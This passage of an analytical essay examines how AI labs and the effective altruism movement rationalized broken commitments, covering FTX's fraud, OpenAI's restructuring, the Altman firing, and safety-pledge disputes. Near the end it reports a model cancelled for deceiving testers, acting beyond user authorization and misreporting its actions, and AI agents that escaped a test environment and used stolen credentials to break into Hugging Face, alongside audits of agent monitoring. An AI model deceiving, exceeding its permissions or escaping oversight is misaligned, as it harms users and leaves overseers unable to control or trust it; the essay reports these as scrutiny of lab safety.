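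Anthropic has argued for legally required safety disclosures partly so that companies can't withdraw them as models become more powerful. Its own reports run to hundreds of pages, but a long report isn't necessarily candid. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### "The stakes are so high that ordinary rules give way"

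This argument is easier to find in critics' accusations than in the labs' own documents. Over 1,000 people have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026. They accuse Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

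The argument still deserves serious consideration, because nearly everyone accepts some version of it. For example, a driver may break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital. If one lie would prevent the deaths of billions of people, refusing to tell it would seem vain.

But breaking a rule can also make the catastrophe more likely. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a lab considers lying to a regulator. The lie has a 90% chance of working, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance of being discovered, which would destroy trust and raise the risk by 2 points. On average, the lie raises the risk by 0.11 points. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected benefit and the expected harm would both be ten times larger, so the lie would still be a mistake.

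High stakes can therefore justify sacrificing something small and separate, such as a deadline or a sum of money. But however high the stakes, whether deceiving people will make the world safer depends on probabilities that a person who wants to lie is badly placed to judge. This worry, which Bandura shared, is part of the case for fixed rules.

Genuine emergencies also tend to be short and visible. The driver has no time to ask permission and will gladly explain to the police afterwards. A lab that spends months training a model has time to consult outsiders, and if its leaders would be unwilling to explain a decision later, the comparison with an emergency doesn't justify it.

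### Telling a reason from a rationalization

Intelligent people can find any of the six arguments persuasive and still be wrong, so it helps to look at how someone uses an argument as well as its content.

People with a real reason can usually say what would make them stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic's leaders ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he names no test that would change their minds. In 2023 Anthropic said that signs of such a world might be sudden and hard to spot, which makes it more important to decide in advance what to look for. Amodei's counterargument is that in applying the RSP, the company repeatedly drew lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". That is a good reason to avoid rigid thresholds, but a company can still say who will decide and what kind of evidence they will consider.

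A reason is also more convincing if somebody wrote it down before it was needed. The writer can still change it, but has to admit the change. Anthropic published its case for working on the most capable models in March 2023, so readers can compare its later decisions with that text. The document is weaker evidence of why the founders started the company, because they had done so two years earlier.

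Another sign that a justification is sound is that the people using it would accept it from a rival. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google's control of advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they distrusted how its leaders were handling the technology. The founders of the next lab could say the same about Anthropic. Someone at Anthropic might think "someone less careful will build it" is a good reason for Anthropic but a poor excuse for a Chinese lab or Elon Musk's xAI. They would need evidence that Anthropic is more careful. Sincerity isn't enough, since the rivals may be sincere too.

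Agreement from people without a stake is the hardest sign to obtain. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, none of whom runs a competing lab. Other signatories do have interests in the field, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Some signatories want AI to advance as fast as possible and others think it may kill everyone, so their agreement is striking. But they endorsed a short public condemnation, and nobody knows how many people declined to sign. A better test would be to ask outsiders with no position to defend to assess the lab's reasoning and numbers before it makes the decision.

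An argument can fail all these tests and still be correct, but it then needs more independent evidence behind it.

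## What does the collapse of FTX show?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was getting rich to give the money away. When it failed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. Bankman-Fried belonged to the effective altruism movement and had become a large funder of AI safety, so many people took the collapse as proof of what happens when someone lets high stakes override ordinary rules. The court record supports part of that reading, but it also shows a good deal of plain lying.

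### How customers' money reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and he controlled both. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell so that other customers could trade easily. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the appeals court opinion upholding his conviction, Judge Barrington Parker (2026) summarized the trial evidence on how money moved between the two companies.

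Some of the money that customers thought they were paying to FTX went into Alameda's bank account instead. Alameda could also take money out through FTX's software. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" into the code, which let Alameda withdraw without limit and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. The privileges dated back to 2019. On the day the programmers first let Alameda's balance go negative, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that its account was just like everyone else's.

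As crypto prices fell, Alameda's net worth shrank from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began recalling their loans. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive and Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, testified that he told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

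A jury convicted FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried in 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that he had repeatedly lied on the witness stand, sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

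Ellison received two years, and Kaplan credited her "very very substantial cooperation", according to an update to The Ringer's trial coverage (2023). Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also testified for the government and avoided prison. Ryan Salame, an executive who pleaded guilty but didn't testify, got seven and a half years.

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX was short of cash but never insolvent. The bankruptcy plan promised most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, but crypto prices had since risen so much that many would have been better off getting their coins back. Some of the money came from a stake in Anthropic that his companies had bought in 2022 for about $500 million. The appeals judges held that none of this mattered because he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed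 he could return it.

Bankman-Fried has few options left. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, and the appeals court ruled against him on June 12. He petitioned the Supreme Court on September 10, and the government's response was due on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, though Trump has sounded reluctant to grant one. The crypto critic Molly White pointed out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he asked for a type of pardon that takes effect only after the sentence ends, so it would restore rights such as voting but wouldn't release him.

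### The money for AI safety

In 2013 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), met Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by taking a highly paid job and donating the income than by working for a charity. Effective altruists call this "earning to give".

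Alameda applied the idea to a whole company. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, the founders planned to donate half the profits, and nearly all the early staff came from the movement. The starting capital also came from the movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

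The giving reached its height in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, which listed AI first among its interests. In less than nine months it gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had counted on that money had to find other funding, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement grants.

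Grantees that had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can sometimes reclaim payments that a company made while insolvent. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The estate also investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety. The largest known repayment in the movement came from Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that then housed CEA and about a dozen other projects. Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that it had paid the estate $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

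### The warnings of 2018

People who had worked with Bankman-Fried distrusted him long before he had billions to give away. Within months of Alameda's launch, its staff couldn't say how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that Bankman-Fried didn't distinguish between the firm's own capital and the money it traded with. Others said he hid dangerous shortcuts and registered himself as sole owner after agreeing to a smaller share.

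In April 2018 Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda Research with Sam Bankman-Fried and had previously run CEA, confronted him together with the rest of the management team. In a document they had drawn up, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

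Around that time and in the following months, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's most influential people. They were MacAskill, Nick Beckstead (who later ran the Future Fund), and Holden Karnofsky (then a leader of Open Philanthropy). At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. TIME based this account on interviews, many of them anonymous, and on emails and documents from the period.

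The known response to concerns about Bankman-Fried was modest. By late 2018, senior people in the movement were debating by email whether he should stay on CEA's board. One of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". In 2019 CEA looked into its dealings with Alameda, and MacAskill reportedly did part of the work. Bankman-Fried left the board that year, and CEA didn't tell TIME why.

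The movement's leaders worked with Bankman-Fried despite any doubts that remained. Beckstead took charge of his philanthropy. In 2022 the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill, including $17.9 million to the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $13.9 million to CEA. That spring MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

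MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an ongoing investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond. After the collapse, MacAskill said he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if the allegations were true, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him too.

There is a reasonable defense of the people who received the warnings. Nobody told them about a specific crime, and prosecutors date the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. Start-up founders often fall out, and some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of old quarrels at CEA. Those who quit also disagreed about how bad Bankman-Fried was. One thought he was a poor manager who kept poor accounts, but this person also said he himself had been free to warn recruits against joining and had received a fair payment for shares that nobody had promised him in writing. Professional investors, who had much more of their own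 money at stake, later put nearly $2 billion into FTX.

But the leaders could have acted differently without foreseeing a theft. The complaints were about honesty and accounting, which anyone should check before taking large sums from a donor. The departure of an entire management team was also evidence, whether or not they believed Mac Aulay. A cautious person could have stayed neutral, or taken the money without recommending him, instead of vouching for him to a stranger.

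Ethical fading does not describe 2018 well, because people were clearly discussing whether Sam Bankman-Fried was trustworthy. It might describe 2022, if by then people had stopped considering that question when they made decisions about grants and introductions. One former colleague of MacAskill's gave TIME a harsher explanation, "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist." Choosing between these explanations would require the messages in which people made those decisions, and few of them are public.

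### What the outside investigation found

Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at the charities, including trustees and project leaders, had known of the criminal fraud.

The trial supported that finding. Jason Halperin (2023), who spoke for the Mintz investigation, noted that Ellison, Wang and Singh had all testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud. All three had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, but they had no obvious reason to protect a charity.

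Still, Mintz's published conclusion is about knowledge of a crime, while the people who gave warnings in 2018 mostly described a dishonest man who kept poor accounts. Someone could have heard all of those warnings without knowing of any fraud. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of criminal activity "isn't the only concern", but published no further details, saying that this could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court.

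Those are real constraints, particularly for an organization facing claims from a bankruptcy estate. They are a weaker reason to publish almost nothing after the settlement. An investigator could have described which kinds of warning reached the leadership, what checks followed and why they failed, without identifying anyone who spoke in confidence.

### Did the ethics cause the fraud?

Bankman-Fried told the jury that "by far the biggest mistake" was having no dedicated risk management team and no chief risk officer. FTX did lack ordinary safeguards. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, wrote that he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls", as quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. Ray also reported that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, and that managers approved payments by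 posting emojis in a chat.

A working board or an independent finance chief might have caught the problem early. But weak controls don't explain why Bankman-Fried had a secret exception for Alameda written into the code or why, as Singh testified, he ordered Singh to backdate and falsify revenue figures. Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money. When Sun said the facts supported none of them, Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all". Bankman-Fried had been dismissing requests for better accounting since 2018, so he was partly responsible for the missing controls.

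Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk is unusually well documented. Ellison testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral", in a passage Kaplan read aloud at sentencing, according to Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Ellison said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on one side, as long as the other side made it twice as good, according to a live report of her words reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023). With a fair coin, that bet has the same expected value as not flipping.

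Sam Bankman-Fried had made similar remarks in public. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats. The chance of the world surviving ten rounds of this game is about 0.1%.

| Bets played | Chance the world survives | Size of the world if it survives | Expected size |
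|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Each bet raises the expected size of the world, so a strictly risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though repeated betting makes the world almost certain to end.

Donors have a respectable argument for taking more risk than other people. A second million dollars improves a rich person's life less than the first did, but it may buy nearly as many malaria nets. The argument is weaker for someone who supplies a large share of a field's funding, because that field suffers badly if he fails. It also does not justify gambling with other people's deposits. A taste for risk can explain enormous bets, but it does not explain the lies, because a risk-neutral trader can still tell customers what he is betting with.

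Naive consequentialism could explain the lies at FTX, because its followers judge a lie by its good and bad effects, as they would any other action. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and that he didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted that view. She said that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal".

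Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, offered a version of this as a reason for leniency, telling the court that his client made decisions "with math in his head" rather than malice in his heart. A prosecutor replied that this meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). Kaplan agreed that Bankman-Fried had been betting on expected value and had weighed the chance of getting caught against the gains.

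This evidence is about Bankman-Fried's general outlook, though, and much of it comes from a witness who was hoping for a shorter sentence. Little public evidence shows that he defended taking the deposits by pointing to the good they would do, and at trial he denied taking customers' money at all. Ordinary criminals also weigh the odds of getting caught, so that calculation doesn't require moral philosophy.

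Others think the altruism was a front. *Sam Bankman-Fried's Hallucinations of Grandeur*, in *The Nation*, describes him as an amoral capitalist with "a fake humanitarianism". Kaplan concluded that "the goal was power and influence". Fortune (2024) noted that he spent more than $93 million on political donations and had once put his chance of becoming president at 5%. Days after the bankruptcy, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a private exchange whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, but added that this wasn't all of it. He later said he had meant corporate image-making, not his charitable beliefs.

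The timing counts against this explanation. Bankman-Fried chose earning to give as a student, years before he had a reputation to protect, and he gave away much of his salary at his first trading job. By 2022 it was hard to tell sincere belief from concern for his image. The Future Fund's $160 million mattered to its grantees, but it was only about 2% of what customers lost, and it won him the friendship of respected people. He could have been acting from both belief and self-interest, as could the New York police officers who made dubious arrests late in a shift.

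Whatever Bankman-Fried's motives, this was deliberate fraud. FTX had promised to keep deposits safe, and he secretly broke that promise while repeating it in public. Ellison's account of growing more willing to lie resembles the slippery slope that Tenbrunsel and Messick described, but the people involved remained aware of the ethical question. Wang testified that he understood the use of customers' money was "wrong". Singh said he had wanted to resign because he was taking part in something "heinously criminal".

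Bankman-Fried's ethics probably made it easier for him to dismiss rules and for colleagues who shared his values to follow him. They weren't enough to cause a fraud, since many other people accepted the same arguments and earned to give without stealing. Fraud doesn't require such a philosophy either, as Madoff showed. The effective altruism movement's practical help is easier to trace. It supplied Alameda's first staff and capital, and its good reputation later helped Bankman-Fried's.

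### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures had grown much faster than its management. Before the collapse, neither of its two charities had a chief executive, and in mid-2022 they shared one in-house lawyer, who had just started. After the collapse, they hired chief executives and more lawyers, strengthened their finance teams, and began background checks on anyone giving more than a set amount. They also introduced formal reporting of conflicts of interest and better protection for whistleblowers. Every board member from before the collapse has since left, for various reasons.

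The biggest change was to break up the organization. CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the other projects were to become independent, with their own boards and staff. A scandal at one should now do less damage to the others, but each small organization has to vet its own donors, and a warning given to one may never reach the rest.

Britain's Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the British charity after FTX failed. It found that the trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties. It criticized a "lack of clarity" about past conflicts of interest but found no evidence that any had gone unmanaged. The inquiry covered the charity's assets and governance, not what the movement's leaders should have concluded about Bankman-Fried in 2018.

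Nobody else has fully established that either. In April 2024, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked whether anyone was being paid to find out what the movement had got wrong (Bensinger (2024), *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*). As far as he knew, nobody was. He first described the Mintz investigation as purely about legal risk, then corrected himself and said it had probably been slightly broader. A board member who had resigned from Effective Ventures also called its scope narrow and wanted a wider inquiry. Someone involved in the movement's early response told Bensinger that the lack of a wider inquiry had little to do with protecting reputations.

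Individual leaders have written about what they learned, but these accounts can't replace an inquiry, because each author chooses what to discuss. After the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers had to testify, and outsiders could compare their answers with the documents. The effective altruism movement has no regulator that could demand such an inquiry, so its funders would have to pay for one into decisions that some of their own leaders made.

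The new safeguards also leave part of the original problem unsolved. Mac Aulay and her colleagues worked for Alameda, so a whistleblowing policy for a charity's staff might not have covered them. They took their concerns privately to friends of the man they were accusing, or to people who would soon work for him. A background check would have helped only if whoever ran it had called the people who quit.

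## What do OpenAI's broken promises and staff disputes show?

Lawsuits and departing employees have revealed an unusual amount of evidence about how OpenAI treats its commitments, and no single explanation fits all of it. OpenAI deliberately gave up being a pure nonprofit, and did so mostly in the open. Its threat to cancel former employees' shares looks most like ethical fading, at least among the staff who passed the threat on. Outsiders can't yet judge two disputes about trust: the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

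The five checks, which compare a stated commitment with what became of it, help to separate these cases.

### From nonprofit to company

When OpenAI began in December 2015, its founders said being a nonprofit would leave them "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2017 they had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, and discussed setting up a company. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, wanted control of it. The others refused, and that September Musk told them to either start something on their own or commit to the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

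Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's president, wrote in his diary in November 2017 that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk, and asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

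Musk left the board in 2018, later founded a rival lab, xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. When *Musk v. OpenAI* went to trial in spring 2026, his lawyers used the diary as evidence that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI answered that he was quoting private notes out of context and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he ran it. Emails from 2017 support OpenAI's claim about the for-profit company. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't decide whether OpenAI had wronged him.

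In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI policy researcher, wrote at the time that the nonprofit status was "part of what attracted me". He said he had come to accept the change because OpenAI had taken many steps to protect its mission and because so many colleagues had already raised the same concern, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Five years later, investors put in $6.6 billion that OpenAI could keep only if it completed a further conversion.

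In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October removed the cap on returns. It also gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and the power to appoint the company's directors.

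Brockman named the ethical question himself in his diary, which rules out ethical fading for at least one founder in 2017. The diary doesn't prove that he lied, because he was explaining why they should avoid a statement that might soon become false, and an honest person might write that as readily as someone afraid of being caught. The more important question is whether anyone later gave Musk that assurance while planning the opposite, which the jury never decided.

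OpenAI announced the 2025 restructuring in advance, but it told the public about the 2019 for-profit arm only after creating it. Brundage's account shows that employees had raised concerns about that arm. The verdict was that Musk sued too late, which usually means that a plaintiff knew enough, or could have found out enough, to sue years earlier. OpenAI did need money to compete with Google, but the change also made its staff and investors very rich, so its leaders had a strong personal reason to find the argument for it convincing. Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI changed course deliberately and may have been more open about it with the public than with Musk.

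### The board that could fire Altman

The nonprofit's control was supposed to protect the mission regardless of what investors wanted. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had led the effort.

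Altman was back as CEO within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run a company whose staff had left. They had also given the staff almost no explanation, so it was easy to believe they had no good reason to fire him.

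More of their reasons came out later. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In testimony given before the *Musk* trial, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he admitted he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

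Murati testified at the trial that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers didn't think a new model needed to go before its internal safety board, and that this wasn't true. If she is right, Altman either lied or was careless about a safety check. Either would be serious, but a false statement to a colleague isn't in itself a sign of ethical fading.

Altman testified that he considers himself honest and trustworthy. He had apologized in 2024 for mishandling a dispute with one director. His defenders on the new board pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using technology that had been publicly available for months. They also relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According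 to OpenAI's summary of the review, concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal.

OpenAI published only that summary, so outsiders can't compare the firm's conclusions with the evidence. Murati and Sutskever also complicated their case against Altman by signing the employees' letter demanding his return, though they may have signed because they thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. The testimony shows that several senior colleagues distrusted Altman, but it doesn't establish who was right about each conversation.

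The episode is more informative about nonprofit control. Altman's public assurance was legally correct but failed in practice because employees' jobs and shares depended more on the company than on the charity above it. The 2025 restructuring kept the nonprofit's power to choose directors but didn't change who would lose out if those directors used their power again.

### Paying for silence

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticize the company and had no end date. Employees who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

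For many employees, that stake was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI was therefore asking the public to trust it on safety while paying for the silence of some of the people best able to judge whether it deserved that trust.

Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's stake. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to do so and carried Altman's signature. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature shows only that he had the chance to know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story and that he was responsible for how long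 it had lasted.

Within days of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kwon said a correction was already under way, but the publicity evidently sped it up.

OpenAI did badly on nearly every check here. It had granted the equity as pay, and employees learned only on leaving that they might lose it unless they signed an agreement to stay silent. The arrangement plainly served the company. In the messages Piper published, a representative told a departing employee that refusing to sign could affect their equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book".

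That remark is probably about as close to ethical fading as a public document is likely to get. The question of whether it is fair to threaten someone's earned pay had become one about paperwork. The people who drafted the terms are harder to judge. A clause requiring that its own existence be kept secret suggests that its author expected objections, but lawyers put confidentiality terms in many contracts by habit. Anthropic, another safety-branded lab, had also put non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements.

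### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another senior researcher.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time (Fortune, 2024). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team never came close to receiving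 20%.

The wording of the promise makes a breach hard to prove. At a steady rate, the team would have received about a fifth of the promised computing power in its first ten months, or roughly 4% of what OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of it later. Its supply of chips was growing fast, so the same amount was becoming a smaller share of the total and easier to spare.

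OpenAI then changed what the promise meant. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and he presented this as the previous year's promise. The new version isn't tied to the 2023 supply, which makes it sound more generous, but it could include training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes, which is useful but does little to solve the problem the team was created for.

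Employees had joined the team partly because of the original pledge, so the restatement matters even if OpenAI met the new target. To revise the pledge openly, OpenAI would have had to say that it no longer thought one team should have so much computing power, and explain why. It could have defended that view, since safety researchers in several groups may make better use of chips than a single team. OpenAI has never published figures that would let anyone check whether it met either version of the pledge.

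The shortage was deliberate in the sense that someone chose to turn down the team's requests. But whoever allocated the chips may have treated each refusal as a scheduling decision between a product deadline and a research request, and never asked whether OpenAI was breaking its word. The allocation records, which are private, would help to show whether they did. Many of the people who might have raised the question left. Besides Leike and Sutskever, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left the staff working on the dangers of advanced AI, including the co-founder John Schulman.

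### Haste before launches

The same month the team broke up, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had sent invitations to a launch party before finishing them. "We basically failed at the process," one said. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

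The timing of the party is more worrying than the length of the tests. A week might be enough for a model only slightly more capable than the last. But once a company has invited the guests, a tester with doubts has to justify spoiling the launch, much as the Thiokol engineers had to prove that Challenger wasn't ready. The year before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models before release. It did test this one, but it is much less clear whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch.

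David Robinson described the same pressure more than two years later. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this approach guarantees regular failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects many passages from the essay.

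Robinson wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also described a training run in which an alarm went off but didn't stop the model. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

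Robinson called his colleagues smart people who "try to make good choices" and didn't accuse them of dishonesty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He considered staying to fight for change, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

This resembles the position of the army captains who had more compulsory training than time. People under that kind of goal pressure can keep putting off the larger question until after the next launch without ever deciding that safety is unimportant. Robinson's account is therefore good evidence of the conditions in which ethical fading develops, but he doesn't identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke. He is also only one former employee, and he hired a public relations firm, though he said he alone decided to speak.

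OpenAI has sometimes slowed down to test its models. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. In the summer of 2025 it postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests. Altman noted that a company can't take such a model back once people have copies.

The clearest example came a few days before Robinson's resignation, when OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models later that month, a pace Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within what users had authorized and on telling them what it had done, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October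 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had also been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

OpenAI gave something up by cancelling a flagship product just before its own developer conference, so the decision is better evidence than any statement of values. It shows that safety tests could still stop a launch. In reply to Robinson, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri made the broader claim that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

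However, the cancellation addresses only part of Robinson's criticism. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Some of the failures Robinson listed happened during training and testing, before any customer was involved, and a company that is strict about the models it releases can still be careless with those it runs internally.

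### Three researchers dismissed

In one of those failures, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents, and METR reported weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hadn't checked the fixes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. On September 12, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A break-in at another company would have been hard to keep quiet, but OpenAI could have commissioned a private review from a consultant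 and published only a paragraph.

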